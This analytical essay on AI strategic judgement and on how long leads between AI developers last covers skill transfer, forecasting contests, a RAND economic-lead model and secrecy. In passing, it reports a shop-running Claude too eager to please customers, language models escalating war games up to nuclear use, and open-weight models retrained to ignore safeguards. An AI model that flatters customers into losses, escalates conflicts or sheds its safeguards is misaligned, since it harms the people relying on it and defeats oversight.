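Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees that current models are narrow. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, partly because learning methods spread from one subject to another. Developers first got reasoning models to work on school mathematics and simple programs, and the same methods also worked for many other tasks.

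Cindy Wu thinks most of the work is turning a vague goal into a score that a model cannot cheat. Patel replies that some scores measure general ability to learn, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. That is a good answer for part of strategy, since a fast learner should adapt sooner to an unfamiliar opponent. But a video game player can see whether a move worked, whereas a foreign government may hide that information or take years to reveal it.

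The Riemann proof depended partly on human judgement. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him.

### What models learn from checkable tasks

Researchers have measured how far skills transfer by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that training on logic puzzles raised scores on pattern-recognition tasks by 13.3%, and that training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made models worse at writing code.

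How well training transfers between fields also depends on the direction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning by the lowest accuracy that could be statistically guaranteed. Training in one field raised this figure in another for nine of the 12 combinations. Mathematics was the most useful field to train on, with a gain of 25.9 points in general reasoning, but it was also the hardest to improve by training on another field.

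Models can also pick up working habits. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese coding model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The model's scores rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on six outside tests. The researchers concluded that it had mainly learned "a way of finishing work", not new facts about programming. The largest gain was on building projects that take hours, longer than any of the training tasks. The model completed five of 20 such projects, up from one, though a difference that small could be partly luck. Persistence would be useful to a strategist, but it doesn't help with choosing a goal.

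All these tests have answers that a program can check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also tested open-ended conversation. They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts at a time. In some runs, a checker compared the model's final answer with the correct one. In others, a preference model trained on people's choices between answers scored the whole reply without seeing a correct answer.

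The table gives some of the results as percentages. The last two columns show how often another AI model judged the trained model's replies to open-ended requests to be better than a reference model's.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, with a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
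| Many subjects, with a checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, with a preference model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, with a preference model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, with a preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved conversation, although some of the gain may come from a raw model learning to give complete answers. Training on chat improved conversation about twice as much on AlpacaEval, and it improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. More checkable data did not close the gap in conversation, as a similar model that other researchers trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

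This is the clearest evidence that skill at checkable work transfers only partly to open-ended work. But Qwen3-4B is tiny by 2026 standards, and the largest models may behave differently. Another limitation is that the scores measure whether a judge likes a single reply, so a persuasive but disastrous plan might score very well.

### Rewards from written criteria

Developers can also ask experts to list the criteria for a good answer. A second model then checks each reply against the list, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets. If a medical answer meets criteria worth 8 points out of 10, it earns a reward of 0.8.

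Gunjal and colleagues tested this idea in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), using questions about medicine and science. On a set of medical conversations, their best model trained this way scored up to 28% higher than one trained with a single overall rating for each answer. The test also scores answers against written criteria, so the result mainly shows that a model can learn to satisfy a checklist, and doesn't show that patients would be better off.

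Invertedpassion describes an industry in which specialists build simulated office tasks for AI companies, and that industry uses criteria of this kind. The blogger expects any resulting superintelligence to be "jagged", meaning much better at some tasks than at others. Criteria can transfer an expert's known standards to thousands of AI agents, which would be very valuable to an actor with a lot of computing power. They are less likely to produce judgement better than the expert's, because a brilliant plan that breaks the expert's rules would lose marks.

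### How many outcomes it takes to recognise good judgement

Training on real outcomes would avoid depending on an expert's opinion, but outcomes are a very noisy guide. Suppose a strategist succeeds in 55% of decisions where an ordinary one succeeds in 50%. A standard test accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and aims for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for how many independent outcomes are necessary:

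n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

A mathematician can confirm that a formal proof is right with one check. The table shows how long it would take to recognise a good strategist who makes one major decision a month, assuming the result of each decision is known immediately.

| True success rate | Independent outcomes needed | Time at one decision a month |
|---|---|---|
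| 51% | 19,600 | 1,600 years |
| 55% | 780 | 65 years |
| 60% | 190 | 16 years |
| 70% | 47 | 4 years |

An organisation can learn faster if it measures how well each decision turned out, instead of counting only successes and failures. But outcomes are often correlated, which slows learning. If each pair of n results has a correlation of r, together they contain as much information about the average as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. If the results of 780 shops in a chain have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because the same recession affects them all, they contain as much information as about ten independent results.

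The chain can largely solve this problem by trying one pricing policy in a random half of its shops and another in the rest, because the recession then affects both groups. A government that signs an alliance cannot observe what would have happened without it, so governments get much less useful feedback on their most important decisions.

Long plans cause a further problem for reinforcement learning. Barak and Edelman point out that if each step might lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching any reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% risk per step, a plan of 100 steps avoids a dead end 37% of the time, and a plan of 1,000 steps 0.004%. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which is impossible in a real war.

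When they wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. It has since produced models that complete programming projects lasting hours, mainly where a program can test the work along the way. Models may learn strategy in the same way if someone finds reliable early signs that a strategy will succeed.

### AI against expert forecasters

Predicting world events is the best available test of judgement that machines can practise in bulk. Each question may take months to resolve, but a tournament can include many at once. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

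The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of AI forecasting bots with a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' scores relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bots' score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
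| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the summer of 2026, the difference between the bots and the professionals was so small that chance alone would produce one at least as large 93.5% of the time. That figure implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way. The bots have almost certainly closed most of the 2025 gap, but the professionals could still be several points ahead or behind.

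The best people still outperformed the bots individually. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the ten best bots.

The gap is also small in other comparisons. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute judged in July that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on the institute's own test. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such contests to exhibition matches.

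The most spectacular evidence is less reliable. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes meeting a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. A gambler with no skill could do this by winning 16 fair double-or-nothing bets in a row, which happens about once in 65,000 attempts. Prediction markets have many users, and those who lose rarely publicise their results. However, Alexander believes the founders he met, and another of them reported beating both the stock market and prediction markets, which is harder to explain by luck.

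*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. That is premature for forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not pull clearly ahead of people, and it has not pulled clearly ahead of the professional team. But the bots' rapid rise suggests that only a hard limit on what anyone can predict would stop them from doing so. If that limit is real, the bots' score should stay near zero in 2027.

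Metaculus could test the idea sooner by averaging the two teams' forecasts. If the average clearly beat both teams, each would have used information the other had missed, so neither could be at the limit.

AI that only matched human forecasters would still be valuable to an actor with a lot of computing power, because a data centre could answer 10,000 questions overnight, far more than ten professionals could. De Neufville says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and describes one that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He once thought that AI's weaker judgement would hold it back, but now thinks forecasters often use judgement as a substitute for analysis they have no time to do.

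Both people and AI can forecast unprecedented events badly. A week before Alpöge announced his proof, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis around 2035. Mowshowitz reports that Claude put the probability of a solution within a 40-day period at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its biggest error, which it later recognised, was failing to consider why someone was asking. A person with good social judgement might have guessed that the questioner had heard something.

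A forecasting score also leaves out much of what a leader needs. De Neufville notes that decision makers want to know why something is likely and what would change that. Suppose a president asks how likely war is with sanctions and without them. The president will choose only one policy, so only one of the forecasts can be tested. An AI could therefore have an excellent record on ordinary questions and still be wrong about the effects of the actions it recommends.

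### Shops, negotiations and war games

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs tested Claude's judgement by letting it run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it gave discounts to employees, who were nearly all of its customers. Newer models ran the shop mostly at a profit, but people could still talk them into bad deals. These models are now well behind the best, so the losses matter less than the kind of weakness they showed. Claude was too eager to please, and its training as a helpful assistant had probably encouraged this.

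AI has done better at negotiating in a game with fixed rules. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players form and break alliances to conquer Europe. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Meta had trained it on messages from about 40,000 earlier games. There is no comparable record of real alliances, which also differ from the game in that members may remember a betrayal for decades.

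War games have produced less reassuring results. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are even older than the one that ran the shop, so current models may be much more cautious.

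A developer could let a stronger model play millions of war games and reward it for winning. Each game would give quick, clear feedback, but the model would learn to defeat the enemy the game's designers had imagined. If they assumed that a country stops fighting when its capital falls, the model would learn to capture capitals.

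## How long a lead lasts against rivals

Rivals can also build war games and train their own models on them, so any advantage that AI brings, in judgement or in mathematics, may be temporary. Technological leads have usually shrunk as others copied the leader, but some AI researchers expect a lead in AI to grow by itself. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a model for the research organisation RAND that allows for both outcomes.

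### A model of growing and shrinking leads

The model compares a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or an alliance. It tracks the gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much of the economy's work AI does), hardware to run AI, and ordinary capital such as buildings and equipment. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's, so a gap of 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much as the follower, and a gap of 4.6 means 100 times as much.

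The leader begins with a head start. Once that has worn off, three equations give the yearly change in the technology gap T, the deployment gap D and the hardware gap H:

change in T = λ_T × T + β × (D or H, whichever is smaller)

change in D = ρ × T + λ_D × D − τ × (any excess of D over H)

change in H = μ × Y + λ_H × H

Y is the gap in income per person, which depends on technology, deployment and capital. Each λ is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink if nothing else affected it. At −0.14, the gap halves every five years as the follower copies the leader. If λ_T is positive, better AI helps to build better AI, so the technology gap grows by itself. The other constants link the gaps: using AI widely generates experience that improves it (β), better AI gets used more (ρ), extra income pays for hardware (μ), and a shortage of hardware holds back deployment (τ).

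A lead can grow even if every gap would shrink on its own. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if

β × ρ > λ_T × λ_D

Suppose both λs are −0.2, which makes the right-hand side 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the lead grows. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, a different loop can have the same effect. The leader spends its higher income on more hardware, which allows wider use of AI. That wider use improves the technology and raises income again.

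### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody has measured β or ρ for advanced AI, so Sytsma let each take any value from 0 to 1 and chose similarly wide ranges for most of the other constants. He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and either fast or slow investment. He counted any lead that widened by itself as a decisive economic advantage, and separately recorded the runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower. To become that much richer within 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

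| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The lead tends to fade | 21% |
| The lead tends to widen, but stays below 100-fold | 28% |
| 100-fold gap, with AI that improves itself | 49% |
| 100-fold gap, driven by reinvestment in hardware | 2% |
| 100-fold gap, driven by the development flywheel | 0.05% (two runs) |

The lead is therefore decisive in 79% of runs, though in the second row the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start mainly widens the gap. With fast investment, lengthening the head start from three months to two years increases the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%, but the share in which the lead fades stays near 20%.

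These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for λ_T, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ_T uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means that AI improves itself by assumption in about five in eight runs. About 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The 5% figure is more relevant for someone who doubts that AI can keep improving itself.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also partly a guess. It assumes that only the leader has automated AI research, that this makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of its technology, and that the follower cannot benefit from a quarter of the extra speed. If progress were only twice as fast, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, the same calculation would give about 0.17, and the technology gap would double every four years instead of every 17 months. Even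 0.17 is too high if the follower also uses AI for research.

### Acting early

Sytsma also tested two sets of measures a follower could take once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and construction. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

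| What drives the gap | Denial, medium | Denial, strong | Containment, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that improves itself | 6% | 12% | 1% |
| Reinvestment or the flywheel | 68% | 93% | 19% |

Acting earlier helps. Strong denial works against self-improving AI about 25% of the time if the follower begins well before the fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force. That fits the runs with self-improving AI best, since against a leader that relies on reinvestment, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points. The second row is also based on only about 80 runs.

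A fivefold gap does not by itself give the leader dominance. At market exchange rates, the United States was already more than six times as rich per person as China in 2024, yet China was still a formidable rival.

### If AI cannot replace everyone

The main model assumes that AI can replace people perfectly in every kind of work. A lead confined to checkable work violates this assumption, because the leader still needs people for everything else. In an appendix, Sytsma replaces it with a formula in which AI and people can be imperfect substitutes:

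effective labour per person = [1 + m^ε]^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

Here m is the amount of AI work for each unit of human work, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. The formula implies that 1% more AI work raises effective labour by m^ε/(1 + m^ε) per cent. The table shows this percentage for different values of m.

| σ | As much AI work as human work | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
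|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 0.50% | 0.91% | 0.99% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 0.76% | 0.91% |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Sytsma considers values of σ above 1, where imperfect substitution mostly changes how fast a gap appears. As AI does more of the work, the result approaches that of the main model. He concludes that imperfect substitution does not necessarily prevent a decisive advantage. Below 1, where many estimates for machines and workers fall, the pattern reverses, and each addition of AI achieves less than the one before.

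This can turn a growing lead into a shrinking one. Suppose β and ρ are both 0.5, the middle of their ranges, and both λs are −0.2. The flywheel's strength is then 0.25, far above the threshold of 0.04. But if σ is 0.5 and the economy has ten times as much AI work as human work, the effect of deployment is 0.09 times as strong. The flywheel's strength falls to about 0.02, which is below the threshold, so the lead shrinks.

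The appendix still assumes that better technology makes every worker, human or AI, more productive, but superhuman mathematics doesn't make a nurse or a builder more productive. If producers need all kinds of work in fixed proportions, a thousandfold improvement in a tenth of the work makes the leader 1.11 times as rich, not 100 times. A lead confined to mathematics, code and chip design could produce the gaps in Sytsma's simulations only if the leader used it to build AI that was good at most other work too.

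### Two companies, the same discoveries

In 2026 the leading companies repeatedly reached similar results at about the same time. The Navier–Stokes proof is the best-known case, but the rival teams did not work in isolation. On September 1, OpenAI heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. "We were curious if ours could do it too," its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, according to Axios. No one is known to have solved either problem by then, and the rumours probably grew out of the related result on the Euler equations that Buckmaster and Alpöge had obtained on August 15.

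The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that nobody expected the company's new model to solve any of the six open prize problems. A false rumour led to the model solving one of them four days later.

Buckmaster suspected that more than a rumour had reached OpenAI, because he and Alpöge had kept their drafts in OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before publication, and Altman says the two approaches appear to differ. But the company could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A company that sells access to its AI may therefore learn from competitors who use it.

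The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is better evidence of independent discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced it on October 26, and Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, reports that they reached it independently. They may not have discovered it on the same day, since a company can hold back a finished result until it hears that a rival is about to publish. The two companies also say that they separately found weaknesses in encryption, but they date the discoveries only to "recent months", so these could have been a week or a whole summer apart.

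The published cases may make leads look shorter than they are, because a company that had found something valuable its rivals had missed would have had good reason to keep quiet. A company loses little by announcing a result that has no practical use. For example, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

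### What a rumour is worth

A company that hears of a rival's success learns that the search is worth paying for. Suppose that before the news, the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is good enough to solve a certain problem. If the model is good enough, a $1 million search succeeds one time in five, so the overall chance of success is 2%. If the company values the solution at $10 million, its expected return is $200,000, which is less than the search costs, so it doesn't start.

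Then it hears that a rival with a similar model has solved the problem. If it now thinks there is a 90% chance that its own model is good enough, the search has an 18% chance of success and an expected return of $1.8 million. The average cost of a success on problems like this has fallen from $50 million to $5.6 million, even though the news included no mathematics.

Details about the result reduce the work further. A company with 50 candidate problems has 100 possible searches to run, because each could turn out to be true or false. Learning which problem was solved leaves two searches, and learning the answer leaves one. A hint about the method may remove most of the remaining work, and the published proof removes all of it.

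This explains why leads among equals are short, but all the examples come from two companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only about 1.4 times as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025. An actor that could run 100 agents instead of 10,000 would have needed a year for the work OpenAI finished in 88 hours, even with the same model and a perfect division of labour. With a much weaker model, it might never have finished.

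A good hint can still greatly help an actor with less computing power. If it cuts the computation a search needs by a factor of 50, it helps as much as having 50 times the computing power for that one problem. Leaders who publish often therefore offset part of their hardware advantage, which secrecy would preserve.

### Years behind in chips, months behind in models

A gap in computing power can be expressed as time. If the follower's capacity grows by a factor of g each year and the leader now has R times as much, the follower will reach the leader's present level in

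ln(R) / ln(g)

years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, so R is about 14. If the site's capacity tripled every year, it would take 2.4 years to reach the present size of Colossus 2. For Huawei's total output of computing power, about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, the delay would be 2.9 years. By then, of course, the leader would have grown too.

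Yet Chinese models trail by much less than that, about 90 days according to estimates cited in Wheatley's December 2026 article. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so these estimates are also a fair guide to the open-weight lag. Epoch AI put that lag at about three months in October 2025, which suggests it has not changed much.

Several things could explain why a gap of years in chips leads to a gap of only months in models. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, including rented ones, and China has more than one large data centre. Followers can read about methods that the leader had to discover by trial and error. They can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Tests on well-specified tasks may also miss weaknesses elsewhere.

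Comparisons of public models also leave out the leader's private ones. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model had been in training only since late August and was already much better at mathematics than the public GPT-6 Astra. If a company uses a new model privately for three months and rivals need another three months to match it after its release, the real lead is six months.

The companies do not expect a lead in hacking to last. In an open letter in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, because the ability to carry them out was becoming cheaper and easier to get. They described "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (quoted in beSpacific, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

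A lead of a few months is long enough to exploit a broken cipher or a stock of secret software flaws, but far too short to design and manufacture a new chip, which took OpenAI and Broadcom nearly two years, or to re-equip an army.

### Keeping a secret and losing one

The leading companies became more secretive during 2026. In July, Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and on a weakened version of AES and named the model that found them. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld even the exact dates of their discoveries and tightened security around their strongest models. A date would have helped a rival work out which model made the discovery, and so whether its own model was already good enough to do the same.

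The companies' statement still revealed a lot. It says that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the new post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to Anthropic's work on lattices. A foreign intelligence agency could conclude that it should study the mathematics of older encryption instead of looking for programming mistakes. The companies could hardly have avoided revealing this, because people need some idea of which encryption is at risk before they will replace it.

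Theft can end a lead much faster than research can. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection could copy in a little over two hours. The thief would still need chips to run it. A thief with 7% of the owner's computing power could run about one agent for every 14 of the owner's, and would fall behind again when the owner trained a better model. A stolen codebreaking method would be worth more, since it might fit on a few pages and run on a modest computer.

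Outsiders sometimes get access to a model without stealing it. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) reports that a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos in April, when Anthropic had shared it with only a few large companies. Anthropic could cut off such users once it found them, which a developer can't do to people running a stolen copy or an open-weight model.

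Knowledge also leaves with employees. People who have helped train a leading model remember which approaches failed, so they can use that knowledge at a rival without taking any files. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it was OpenAI's biggest competitor.

Followers can rent some of the computing power they lack. Renting 10,000 H100 chips for 88 hours at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $1.8 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford. Renting works well for attacking a single problem with a model the follower already has. It is much less useful for training a leading model, which takes far more chips for months at a time. The owners of the chips may also want them for their own work.

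### What governments can do to a lead

The American government already examines some models before release and has rejected or pulled back several of them, according to VandeHei's Axios report, shared by interstice (2026) in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The NSA plays a larger part than the public knew, and the report compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The report does not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted.

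Such a review could lengthen or shorten a lead. Suppose a follower is 90 days behind because it trains on the answers of each new American model. A 60-day review also delays the follower by 60 days, so the developer and the government have the model to themselves for 150 days. If the follower instead makes its discoveries independently, the same review leaves American customers with the better model for only 30 days instead of 90. The developer also loses two months of sales that would have helped pay for its next chips.

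Export controls apply to hardware, where the gap is widest, but they take years to have their full effect because chips a country already owns keep working. A ban on selling chips to a country also does not by itself stop its companies from renting the same chips abroad.

In Sytsma's simulations of denial, the follower restrains the leader. American controls restrain a follower, which tends to widen the gap, so his results are of little use in predicting whether those controls will succeed. To restrain the United States, China would have to find something that American companies cannot do without. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which many electronic components and machines need. Taiwan and the Netherlands have more direct power over the leader, since TSMC makes the best AI chips and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest circuits.

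Governments and companies can also limit what customers may do with a model, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing with attacks on encryption. These limits keep a dangerous ability away from most people while the companies and the NSA still have it. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to ignore its safeguards. If open-weight models are about 90 days behind, restrictions on a newly released model can keep its abilities out of general use for only about 90 days.
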